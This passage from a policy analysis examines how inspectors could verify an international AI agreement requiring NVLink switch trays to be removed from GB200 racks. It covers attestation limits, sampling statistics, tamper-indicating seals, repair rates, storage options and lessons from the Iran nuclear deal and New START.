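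The reference values identify the firmware, not the individual device. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains that they leave out serial numbers. The device's identity comes from its certificate. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* says this certificate originates at the facility that installs the switch tray's signing key. Inspectors could get the reference values without the operator's help, because NVIDIA publishes them through a service described on a wiki page of the internet standards body IETF.

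A check can fail even when no one has cheated. NVIDIA has reported that a permanent memory repair on some Hopper GPUs changed their measurements and made attestation fail with older drivers. An ordinary firmware update also changes the hashes, so inspectors would have to update the baseline record as operators maintained their racks.

Attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer. NVIDIA runs its own verification service, and its certificates are the basis for trusting every key. China might suspect that the US government could make NVIDIA certify a false key, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives untrusted suppliers as an example of the "severe security challenges" in relying on features built into AI chips.

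| Electronic evidence | What it shows | Who controls the reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The parts and firmware that the management controller lists | The operator |
| Rack map | Where the operator says each tray is | The operator |
| Link report | Which NVLink connections the GPU driver lists as active | The operator, whose system runs the driver |
| Attestation | A genuine device answered, and which firmware it has | The device signs, but the operator can block or redirect the request |

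### Why electronic evidence cannot stand alone

NVIDIA already has a tool that checks a whole configuration, but only for Hopper-generation servers with eight GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the tool counts the GPUs and switch chips, attests each one and then checks that they are connected as expected. The sample output in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* lists eight GPUs and four switches, all of which pass.

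This tool confirms that the expected parts are present, but verifying an agreement to remove switch trays requires evidence that they are absent. The tool gets no signed response from a tray that has been removed, switched off or cut off from the network, so its results don't distinguish between these cases. It also takes its count from the server under inspection, so altered software could omit a device.

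*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. Electronic evidence can expose a violation but cannot establish compliance. One active NVLink connection in a stripped rack would show that something was wrong, but inspectors who found 1,296 inactive connections would still have to look inside the rack to confirm compliance.

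Signatures would be more useful for checking the removed trays. An operator could hand over broken or imitation trays and keep the working ones. To prevent this, inspectors could have every switch tray sign a challenge before it is removed, and later power up a random sample in storage and repeat the test. A tray with a different key, or no key, would be a substitute.

### Signed component lists

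Computer makers similarly need to show that nobody swapped a part between the factory and the customer. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, designed the platform certificate for this purpose. The manufacturer signs a list of a computer's components, which can include their serial numbers, and ties the list to a key in the computer's security chip. The US standards agency NIST demonstrated the method with several manufacturers in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022). The customer checks the computer against the list on delivery and can repeat the check while the computer is in use.

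Factory parts lists would help inspectors identify components removed before their first visit. A baseline record can only describe the rack as inspectors first find it, so if an operator had already hidden some network cards or switch trays, they would record the altered rack as normal.

The standard also allows later certificates that mark a component as added, modified or removed. An inspectorate could sign one after each removal, but the certificate would be only as reliable as the inspectors who watched the work. A platform certificate normally covers one computer, so a GB200 rack would need one for each of its 27 trays. The spine has no processor or security chip, so inspectors would have to list it separately.

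### Laser scans

Nuclear inspectors need to know whether a plant's pipework still matches its declared design, since an extra pipe could divert nuclear material. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the International Atomic Energy Agency has checked this with a laser scanning system developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The system measures the distance to a very large number of points and builds a three-dimensional model. Software then highlights where the model differs from an earlier scan, so inspectors do not have to compare hundreds of pipes by eye.

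Inspectors could scan the front and rear of each row of racks. Comparing earlier and later scans should reveal a tray in a slot that was empty, or a new bundle of cables between racks. But a scanner measures only visible surfaces, so it would miss a network card inside a tray or a cable behind other cables. A single optical fiber cable is only a few millimeters thick and may not stand out in a bundle. Ordinary maintenance also moves cables, which would cause false alarms. Inspectors could therefore use scans to check slots and main cable routes, and close-up photographs to check individual sockets.

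### How many racks to open

Inspectors could check every rack for empty switch slots instead of a sample. At two minutes per rack, one person could look at all 1,389 racks of a 100,000-GPU site in about 46 hours. Sampling is for violations that are not visible from outside, such as network cards that the operator has put back inside the compute trays.

Suppose the operator has refitted a fraction f of the racks. A rack chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − f, and n such racks are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one refitted rack, that probability must be no more than 5%:

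n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

If 5% of the racks have been refitted, n = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so inspectors must open 59 racks. The formula assumes a very large site. At a smaller one, each clean rack that inspectors open raises the odds that the next is refitted, so they need slightly fewer:

| Share of racks refitted | Racks to open at a very large site | Racks to open at a site with 1,389 |
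|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 58 |
| 1% | 299 | 267 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 483 |
| 0.1% (one rack in the smaller site) | 2,995 | 1,320 |

If a small share f of the racks has been refitted, inspectors would have to open roughly 3 / f racks to find one, so halving the share doubles the number. The size of the site matters much less. At a site with only 100 racks, inspectors would still have to open 45 to find one of five refitted racks.

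Sampling works well if an operator needs many racks with working NVLink. Training Llama 3.1 in 60 days would take 113 of them, or 8% of the site, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by opening 35 racks at random. If the operator needs only one, inspectors would have to open nearly every rack to be confident of finding it. At the speed assumed for Llama 3.1, a single intact rack would take about six months to reach the highest training threshold in MIRI's draft agreement, or about two months with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that MIRI assumes.

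The work needed to open a rack depends on how many trays inspectors remove. Based on the earlier estimates for moving trays and restarting a rack, removing and reinstalling all 18 compute trays would take about 20 technician-hours per rack, or roughly 150 technician-days for 59 racks. Pulling one random tray from each of the 59 racks would take about seven technician-days, plus the time to remove the covers. Checking one tray would be as informative as checking all 18 if every tray in a refitted rack had its network cards back.

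An operator might refit only half the trays in each rack to make detection harder. Checking one random tray per rack would then detect a refitted rack only half the time, so f in the formula falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Inspectors would have to check 119 racks, which would take about 15 technician-days, still a tenth of the work of emptying 59 racks.

These odds hold only if the operator cannot predict which racks inspectors will open, so inspectors should draw the sample after they arrive. They should also give little notice, because by the earlier estimates 200 technicians could refit the switch trays in 113 racks in a day and remove them about as quickly. Seals and cameras would have to cover the time between visits. The technicians would also be potential witnesses, and Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs and staff interviews partly because these methods need no complex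 new technology.

### What a record reveals

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, since the openness a state needs to show compliance may make it less secure. They assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so even a record of hardware could be sensitive.

A configuration record contains no models or training data, but it could still reveal sensitive information. Serial numbers, combined with sales records, could expose chips an owner had bought through smugglers. Cable routes reveal how many chips work together and how the operator designed the cluster. A list of firmware versions would show an attacker which known security flaws remained open. Photographs may include nearby equipment that the agreement doesn't cover, which is one reason to keep AI data centers away from sensitive sites where possible, as Harack and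 colleagues advise.

The agreement could limit what inspectors collect. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool packages event logs, health data, firmware versions and the hardware inventory into one file, and inspectors need only part of it. The management controllers support read-only accounts, so inspectors would not need the power to shut down trays or change settings. The record could state only whether each part's firmware matched an approved version.

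Inspectors could also leave the full record at the site and take away only a hash of each rack's entry. Any change to an entry would change its hash, so the operator could not rewrite the record without detection. Serial numbers follow patterns that an outsider could guess and test against the hashes, so the operator would have to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. On a later visit, the operator would disclose only the entries for the racks that inspectors had chosen, or about 4% of the site's racks for a sample of 59.

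If the serial numbers are hidden, inspectors cannot tell whether an operator has declared the same tray at two sites. As a compromise, the operator could disclose the serial numbers of the removed switch trays and hide the rest. Inspectors need the switch-tray numbers most, because using existing trays is the easiest way to restore NVLink, and these numbers reveal little about how the operator uses the GPUs.

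## How could racks and removed parts be sealed?

Inspectors could not watch 1,389 racks continuously, so they would need seals that show whether anyone has opened a cover since their last visit. Nuclear inspectors already use several kinds, and most of them would work in a data center. The main practical difficulty would be repairs, because compute trays fail often. If technicians had to break a seal for every repair, a broken seal would soon be weak evidence of tampering.

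### The seals nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts seals on containers, doors, important machinery and its own cameras. The IAEA says its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

The traditional metal seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin. An inspector loops a wire around the item and snaps the capsule shut over the ends. To check the seal, the inspector examines the wire, cuts it and takes the wire and capsule to Vienna, where staff verify the unique markings inside the capsule, according to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*. Inspectors can check a newer aluminum and plastic model on site. They take three photographs when attaching it and compare them with new ones on the next visit. This model is gradually replacing the metal seal, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving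 the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

A second type, the COBRA seal, uses a cable of many optical fibers. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, so light shining through the cable forms a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with a later photograph. *IAEA Safeguards* reports that the IAEA uses about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually together with metal ones.

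Electronic seals send light around a fiber loop and record when the loop opens. Inspectors can read them remotely and link them to cameras. The IAEA has begun replacing its older electronic seal with a new model, which it has installed at eight facilities in four countries. Remote reading would be the main advantage for AI racks, because an electronic seal could raise an alarm the same day it was broken, whereas inspectors would discover a broken metal or COBRA seal only on their next visit.

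### How reliably seals reveal tampering

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) describes 289 attacks on a wide range of seals, many of which were in critical use. In these independent tests, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States defeated every seal quickly, using simple methods available to almost anyone. High-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones.

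In the team's tests, defeating a seal took four minutes on average, with times ranging from three seconds to two hours, according to a press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Most of the attacks involved opening the seal, closing it again and repairing any damage. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than a second to the average time. At four minutes per seal, one person could open and reclose two seals on each of 113 racks in about 15 hours.

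The tests are more than 20 years old, so they don't show how well the IAEA's newest seals would perform. Johnston and colleagues also found that simple changes to a seal, or to how it was used, could often make it far more effective, but users almost never made them. Using two different types of seal together, as the IAEA does with COBRA and metal seals, forces an attacker to defeat both. Before an agreement relies on any seal, each side should have its own experts try to defeat it.

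### Where the seals would go on an NVL72

Nobody seems to have published a design for sealing a stripped NVL72. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that someone still has to design and manufacture. The following layout is inferred from the hardware:

- **Switch slots.** The nine empty slots are next to one another, so a single steel cover could close them all, with one seal joining it to the frame. The cover should also have a top and bottom. Otherwise, a technician who had removed a neighboring compute tray might be able to reach into the slots.
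- **Rear of the rack.** A second barrier would close the space where the spine was. The cartridges go in from behind, so this barrier alone would stop anyone refitting the original spine without breaking a seal. It should be a metal mesh, so that cooling air can escape and inspectors can see that the space is empty.
- **Coolant and NVLink connectors.** Each empty slot needs caps on its coolant supply and return, or 18 per rack. Caps on the compute trays' NVLink connectors would keep out dirt and add a step to any refit. Both sets are behind the sealed covers, so they need no seals of their own.
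- **Network ports.** Permitted work may need only one of a compute tray's 12 network ports. A plate over the front could cover the rest, with a single seal per tray. The permitted cable would lead to a bandwidth limiter in a sealed box. If the agreement also removed the ConnectX-7 cards, the same seal should secure the tray's lid.

Technicians could still slide out a compute tray and replace it without touching the switch-slot cover or the rear barrier.

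A site with 1,389 racks would need 2,778 seals for the slots and rears, and another 25,000 for the port covers. The port covers alone would need more seals than the roughly 23,000 the IAEA has at nuclear facilities worldwide. Inspectors would probably check a random sample of the seals.

### How often repairs would break the seals

Published failure rates vary widely, partly because companies count different things. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 256 came from the GPUs or their memory, by the counts in Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3-related interruptions to Llama 3*. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs.

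For newer hardware, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days in a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. Some operators have lower rates. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how one developer reduced the share of machines failing each day from 2% to 0.1%, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM.

Scaled to 100,000 GPUs and 30 days, and assuming eight GPUs per server where the source counts machines, these rates give:

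| Source | Published rate | Events per month at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| *ReviveMoE*, citing IBM | 2% to 5% a month | 250 to 625 |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | 0.1% of machines a day | 375 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 860 |
| Data Center Dynamics, on Llama 3.1 | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 1,420 |
| Lablup | 17 in 55 days on 504 GPUs | 1,840 |
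| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 2,400 |

The two figures from Salpekar and colleagues do not agree. Their measured rate works out to an interruption about every 50 minutes at this scale, not every 18 minutes.

Many interruptions end with a restart and need no repair. In the Meta run on 32,000 GPUs, about 55% of interruptions came from parts inside the server that a technician might have to replace, such as GPUs, memory and drives. Applying that share to the two Meta rates gives about 470 and 1,300 repairs a month. Removing NVLink would prevent some faults, since five of Lablup's 17 failures were NVLink errors. A reasonable range is therefore 250 to 1,300 tray repairs a month, with 500 as a working figure.

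If a single seal enclosed each rack, every repair would break it. Putting separate seals on the switch slots and the rear would limit broken seals to work behind those covers, where little can fail except the power bar and coolant pipes. Cooling faults caused two of the 678 interruptions in the Meta run, which would mean two or three a month at this site. Liquid-cooled racks may leak more often, so the higher estimate below assumes that 1% of racks need such work each month.

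| Type of seal | Seals at the site | Seals broken per month |
|---|---|---|
| One around each whole rack | 1,389 | 250 to 1,300 |
| One on the switch slots and one on the rear | 2,778 | 3 to 14 |

A site with 500 repairs a month would have to replace whole-rack seals 6,000 times a year. That is more than a fifth as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. If an inspector spent two hours on each repair, the site would need six full-time inspectors. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

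Whole-rack seals would also make cheating easier to hide. An operator who refitted 113 racks over a month would open about four racks a day, which could pass unnoticed among 17 ordinary repairs a day. With slot and rear seals, inspectors would normally see fewer than one opening every two days, so four a day would be obvious.

### Replacing a tray without an inspector

The port covers are harder to reconcile with repairs because they are attached to the tray, so every replacement tray needs a new one. To solve this, inspectors could check and seal a stock of spare trays in advance. A technician would then install a sealed spare and put the failed tray in a locked room until the inspectors' next visit. If they visit monthly, 500 spares, or 2% of the trays at the site, would be enough in a typical month.

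Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with Sweden's planned underground store for spent fuel, where shipping casks will need to be sealed and unsealed almost daily for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), sending inspectors to handle every seal would be too great a burden. The paper considers seals that the operator's staff could handle instead.

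Failed trays need as much attention as their replacements, because an operator could declare working trays broken and move them to a hidden site. Five hundred trays contain 2,000 GPUs, enough for almost 28 racks. Inspectors should check the GPUs' identifiers before any tray leaves.

Operators could make fewer repairs by retiring unreliable machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* also notes that machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, even after repair.

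Few seals would have to be opened to replace permitted cables. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a monthly failure rate of 0.057% for the links between network cards and switches at the Chinese company Alibaba. At that rate, if each of the 25,000 trays kept one cable, about 14 would fail each month.

Electronic seals would sometimes fail too. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems work in more than 99.9% of uses. Even a 0.1% failure rate would affect about three of the 2,778 slot and rear seals each time inspectors read them all. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that AI chips break down so often that losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering. An alarm should therefore lead to a check of the camera footage and, if necessary, a visit.

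### Cameras, random visits and hidden radios

Cameras would help inspectors distinguish a repair from a refit. A switch tray on a lift, or two people carrying a spine cartridge, should be easy to recognize on video. If the racks stand in rows of 20, the site would need about 140 cameras to watch the front and rear of every row, which is about a tenth of the number the IAEA operates worldwide.

The operator would control the building's electricity and network, so the cameras would have to work without either. The IAEA's current camera has long-lasting batteries and a tamper-indicating housing, and it encrypts its recordings. The agency has also started using image-recognition software to review footage, which has greatly reduced inspectors' review time.

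A laser curtain, which detects anything that enters a defined area, could replace many of the rear seals. The IAEA uses laser curtains in some nuclear stores instead of sealing each container, and by the end of 2024 it had installed them at five facilities in four countries. One curtain might cover the rear of a whole row of racks, where technicians would have little work to do once the spines were gone.

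Random visits would still be necessary, because cameras cannot see inside a tray or reveal a skillfully repaired seal. Scher and Thiergart also rely on both cameras and random visits, and they want inspectors to monitor the supply of network equipment so that nobody can substitute a faster cable that looks like an approved one.

Sealing the ports doesn't stop a radio hidden inside a tray from transmitting, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a metal cage around each pod. They cite an experiment in which separate groups of chips efficiently trained billion-parameter models over 500 Mb/s links, a speed that a 5G radio can match. Their low-bandwidth version of Llama 3.1 training would need only about a fifth of that bandwidth per pod.

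Each group of chips to be isolated under the agreement needs its own cage. Shielding the whole building would block signals to the outside but not between racks, and a cage around a rack would not separate its trays. Technicians would have to open the cage for every repair, so it would be better to leave its door unsealed and watch it with cameras. A closed door blocks radio signals with or without a seal. Wireless electronic seals, which the IAEA is developing, would need an antenna outside the cage.

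### What to do with the removed parts

Sealing the site's 12,500 switch trays and 5,600 spine cartridges in a warehouse would be much easier than sealing racks, because nobody would need to repair the stored parts and seals on a few doors could cover them all. The warehouse's location would determine how much warning other countries had before the parts were reinstalled.

**Storage at home** would add almost no warning time, because a government could break the seals and have parts back at the racks within a day or so. It could also keep inspectors out while it decided what to do. According to a June 2026 resolution of the IAEA (2026), the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for nearly a year. Refusing access would itself be a warning, but inspectors would no longer know whether the parts were still there.

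**Storage abroad** would require the government to get the host country's consent to recover the parts, and shipping and customs would then probably take days to weeks. If the host refused, the government would have to find replacements, which would take as long as if the parts no longer existed. Both sides would have to trust the host to refuse an improper request and to return the parts if the agreement ended.

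**Destroying the parts** would give the longest warning, possibly years for a country without NVIDIA's help. But the United States could order replacements from NVIDIA. Making 12,500 switch trays would take one to two months at the production rate implied by the earlier estimates of existing trays, provided the factories were still making them.

| Choice | Extra warning before a refit | Can the owner restore NVLink if the agreement ends? |
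|---|---|---|
| Store at home | About a day | Yes, quickly |
| Store abroad | Days to weeks with the host's consent, otherwise as for destruction | Yes, after shipping |
| Destroy | One to two months with NVIDIA's help, possibly years without it | Only with new parts |

Spines are relatively cheap and another company could eventually make them, so an agreement could require operators to destroy the spines but store the switch trays abroad. Restoring NVLink would then require both a new spine and the host country's cooperation.

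### How often inspectors would have to look

A seal shows that someone has broken the rules but does not stop them, so other governments need time to respond before the violation succeeds. In the worst case, the operator starts just after a visit. The longest safe gap between visits is then:

longest gap = time to finish the violation − time needed to respond

The response to a broken seal may take a while. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that when Iran removed seals from a uranium facility in 2005, the IAEA's governing board held an emergency meeting within days, but didn't formally find Iran in noncompliance until its next regular meeting, in September. After Iran removed more seals in January 2006, the board referred the case to the UN Security Council in early February. The estimates below are demanding because they allow only seven days for a response.

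Suppose the forbidden work is a training run as large as Llama 3.1. It takes 113 racks 60 days, or 6,780 rack-days. An operator would not have to wait for the whole site, because each rack could join the training as soon as it was ready. If technicians refit r racks a day, r × t racks are running after t days, and together they have completed r × t² / 2 rack-days. The run therefore finishes after:

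t = √(2 × 6,780 / r)

By the earlier labor estimates, 200 technicians could refit the switch trays and transceivers in about 104 racks a day, or about 43 a day if they also had to refit the spine. An operator could instead reconnect only the transceivers, which would take two days for the whole site, and train without NVLink at one third to two thirds of normal speed.

| What the operator puts back | Time to finish the run | Longest gap between visits |
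|---|---|---|
| Transceivers only | 9 to 17 days | 2 to 10 days |
| Transceivers and switch trays | 11 days | 4 days |
| Transceivers, switch trays and spines | 18 days | 11 days |

These times assume that the parts are on site and that everything works immediately, so a real refit would be slower. But an operator could start training without NVLink while the refit continued, and finish sooner.

Nuclear inspection schedules would be far too slow for AI sites. The IAEA checks the quickest routes to a weapon most often, but its shortest category covers any route that would take two years or less. An AI site might need visits every few days, which in practice would mean stationing inspectors there or using electronic seals that raise an alarm immediately.

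Visits would not help enforce a very low limit on training. One rack would take about 64 days to reach the highest threshold in MIRI's draft agreement, so 1,389 racks working together could in principle reach it in just over an hour. Inspectors would need to detect the first reconnected racks, because once the whole site was connected it would be too late to respond.

If the removed parts were sent abroad, the seals on the slots and rack rears could be checked less often. Monthly checks would be frequent enough if replacements took months to obtain. Sending parts abroad would not help with the network ports, because operators can buy new transceivers within days. The ports and bandwidth limiters are therefore the best places for electronic seals and constant camera coverage. Sealing one limiter box per rack would require 1,389 electronic seals, compared with 25,000 for the port covers.

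## What happened when earlier agreements disabled equipment by removing parts?

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed most of its uranium centrifuges and their connecting pipes and put them in monitored storage. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia that took effect in 2011, the United States removed components from bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. Neither change was permanent, and Russia disputed the American conversions for that reason until the treaty ended.

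### What Iran removed

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the form that reactors and weapons use. One machine separates very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, which passes the gas from machine to machine. Removing the pipes therefore leaves a centrifuge almost useless, but a GPU can still do a great deal without NVLink.

The 2015 nuclear deal reduced Iran's first-generation centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,100, of which 5,060 could continue enriching uranium, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges by January 16, 2016, six months after the negotiating countries announced the agreement. About 11,000 of these came from the main plant at Natanz, including 1,000 of a more advanced type, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

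The exact list is in *Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Besides the surplus centrifuges, Iran had to remove the cascades' gas pipes, valves and pressure sensors, and the frequency inverters that control the motors. At the underground Fordow plant, it also had to remove electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps, and in one wing the blocks the centrifuges stood on. Most of this equipment went to Hall B of the Natanz plant.

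The annex disabled other equipment in different ways. The last column of this table gives the closest equivalent in a GB200 rack, which is a judgment and not part of the agreement:

| Equipment | What Iran had to do | Closest equivalent in a rack |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus centrifuges and pipework | Store them at Natanz | Storing switch trays and spines at the data center |
| Four cascades at Fordow | Leave them in place, without the pipes that let one cascade feed another | Disconnecting racks from one another |
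| One cascade at the Natanz pilot plant | Take out the rotors and controls, and inject epoxy resin into the pipes | Gluing up the NVLink connectors |
| Reactor vessel at Arak | Remove it and fill its openings with concrete | Destroying the switch trays |

Iran could keep testing some newer centrifuges with uranium, but only if welded pipes mixed the enriched gas back into the leftover gas. This let the machines run without building up a stock of enriched uranium. A bandwidth limiter in a data center would similarly leave the chips running but restrict what they could do together.

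### How inspectors watched the stored parts

Iran agreed to continuous monitoring of the stored equipment for 15 years. IAEA inspectors could visit the relevant buildings at Natanz every day if they asked, and could use electronic seals that transmitted their status within the site. Iran also agreed to allow 130 to 150 designated inspectors to work in the country, though not necessarily all at once.

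The stored centrifuges also served as spare parts. Once the IAEA confirmed that a permitted machine had failed, Iran could replace it with a stored one of the same type. Iran could make more first-generation machines only once its stock had fallen to 500, and then no faster than the existing ones broke down.

The monitoring also covered manufacturing. For 20 years, inspectors were to track every rotor tube and bellows, two components that are hard to make, and Iran had to declare the machines that produced them. Without these checks, Iran could have obeyed the storage rules while building a second set of centrifuges elsewhere.

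### How quickly Iran could reverse the removal

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the following year. No official figure seems to exist for how long Iran took to reinstall the stored machines. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, within a week of announcing that it would, but it used centrifuges that had stayed in place. The restart therefore shows how quickly a country can reconnect equipment, but doesn't show how long reinstalling it from storage would take.

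Workers removed 13,000 centrifuges in the 186 days after the announcement, an average of at least 70 a day. Reinstalling them all at that pace would take about six months, and it would probably take longer because the pipes have to be airtight. By the earlier estimates for a site with 100,000 GPUs, 200 technicians could refit all 12,500 switch trays in 11 days. If a country stored the removed parts at home, there would therefore be much less warning of reinstallation for racks than there was for centrifuges.

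Monitoring also failed when Iran stopped cooperating. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites by November 2026. Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began, and the IAEA did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material.

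### What the United States converted

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the higher limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly bring back into service. The treaty let a country take a launcher or bomber out of the count by making it incapable of delivering nuclear weapons. The United States used this option for two kinds of equipment:

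- **Submarine launch tubes.** Its 14 Ohio-class submarines have 24 missile tubes each. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, counts 20 per submarine still in operation after the conversion, which means that the navy disabled 56 in all. The navy apparently removed the gas generators that push the missiles out and bolted the covers shut.
- **B-52H bombers.** The air force planned to convert 30 aircraft in service and 12 in storage, according to the 307th Bomb Wing's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* later counted 41 conversions.

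The work on the B-52 bombers resembles what an agreement might require on a server rack. According to a Russian description quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, an article on a military news site, technicians removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons and its connection box, and fitted a plate to block the switch's position. They also took out cable connectors and capped the loose wire bundles. The aircraft could still fly and drop conventional bombs.

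Russia could check the results during on-site inspections, and the treaty allowed up to 18 of these a year. The converted bombers also had to look different from the outside to make monitoring easier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. TWZ reports that the nuclear-capable aircraft have two prominent antennas on the rear fuselage.

### Why Russia objected

In February 2018, when the treaty's limits came into force, Russia said it could not confirm that the 56 tubes and 41 bombers were incapable of carrying nuclear weapons. It also disputed four silos that the United States used for training and did not count. The disputed launchers totaled 101, about an eighth of the 800 allowed. That December, in an unusual step, Russia complained directly to members of the US Congress.

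The main complaint was that the United States could undo the changes. A navy that has removed a gas generator can install another and unbolt the cover. The United States answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes while it was in force.

The treaty's wording partly supported each side. Its protocol listed several ways to convert a launch tube, including making it too small for a missile or removing critical components, and either was enough. But the protocol also required that the other side be able to confirm the results. If the method was ambiguous, the converting country had to demonstrate it, but the protocol did not specify what would happen if the other side remained unconvinced. Negotiators seem to have left the procedures loose partly because Russia had found those of an earlier treaty too expensive.

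The American case depended on inspections, which stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the dispute. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces in March (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). When the treaty expired in February 2026, Russian inspectors had not been able to check a converted bomber or tube for almost six years.

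### What happened after the treaty ended

The bomber conversions were reversible. After the agreement expired, TWZ quoted the US Air Force as saying that it has the capability and training to make all its B-52s nuclear-capable again if the president orders it. Congress had already authorized this, but the government has announced no plan to do it.

Restoring nuclear capability to the converted B-52s would probably be cheap. The air force estimated the cost at $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*), or $150,000 per aircraft if that covers all 30 converted aircraft still in service. A retired B-52 pilot at a US think tank thought the wiring was probably still in place and technicians could reinstall the missing parts without much difficulty. But Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, expected the cost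 to be high.

No treaty has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In July, Russia's UN envoy in Geneva blamed the expiry on American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The converted bombers and tubes are part of that capability, but the United States could also expand its force by putting more warheads on existing missiles.

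### What carries over to server racks

Both cases support removing the connecting parts as a way to disable equipment without destroying it. They also suggest that the parties should agree on the exact method before work starts. Negotiators could test a method by removing the parts from one rack and letting engineers from the other side try to restore it. If the engineers restored it faster than the agreement assumed, the parties could choose a stricter method before disabling thousands of racks. They would also need a rule for what happens if one side still objects, which New START lacked.

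Disputes over reversibility matter most when removing parts exempts equipment from a limit. Each converted bomber freed a place under the American limit, so Russia had an interest in whether the conversion could be reversed. MIRI's draft AI agreement would avoid this problem because a stripped rack would still count at its full computing power. If negotiators instead let owners count a stripped rack as 18 small machines, they could expect the same dispute.

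The Iran agreement let Iran keep its surplus centrifuges at home but required it to sell most of its enriched uranium abroad or dilute it. An AI agreement would make a similar distinction if it sent the switch trays abroad but let the country keep the rest of its server racks.

The annex's rules on centrifuge production are also a precedent for registering new switch trays as well as the removed ones.

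### What does not carry over

Inspectors would have to rely on samples and serial numbers much more for AI racks than they did for American launchers and bombers or Iranian centrifuges, because there are more items to check. The United States converted fewer than 100 launchers and bombers, and Russia could learn where each one was. Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, but from only two sites. A single data center with 100,000 GPUs would yield almost that many switch trays, and at least 120,000 trays probably exist worldwide.

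The governments that made these agreements controlled the equipment and could order the work, but private companies own most AI racks and often rent them to customers in other countries. A government would need laws to make the owners comply, and perhaps money to compensate them. Owners would also worry about trade secrets. Under the Iran agreement, the IAEA was to protect commercial and industrial secrets, but its inspectors were not dealing with competing companies that shared a building.

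If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared site in Iran, settling a dispute over access could take 24 days: 14 for talks with Iran, seven for the other parties to consult and three to carry out the result. A 24-day wait would still leave time to interrupt a 60-day training run on 113 racks. But by the earlier estimates, a site with 1,389 racks could refit its links and finish the same run in nine to 18 days, before the wait was over.

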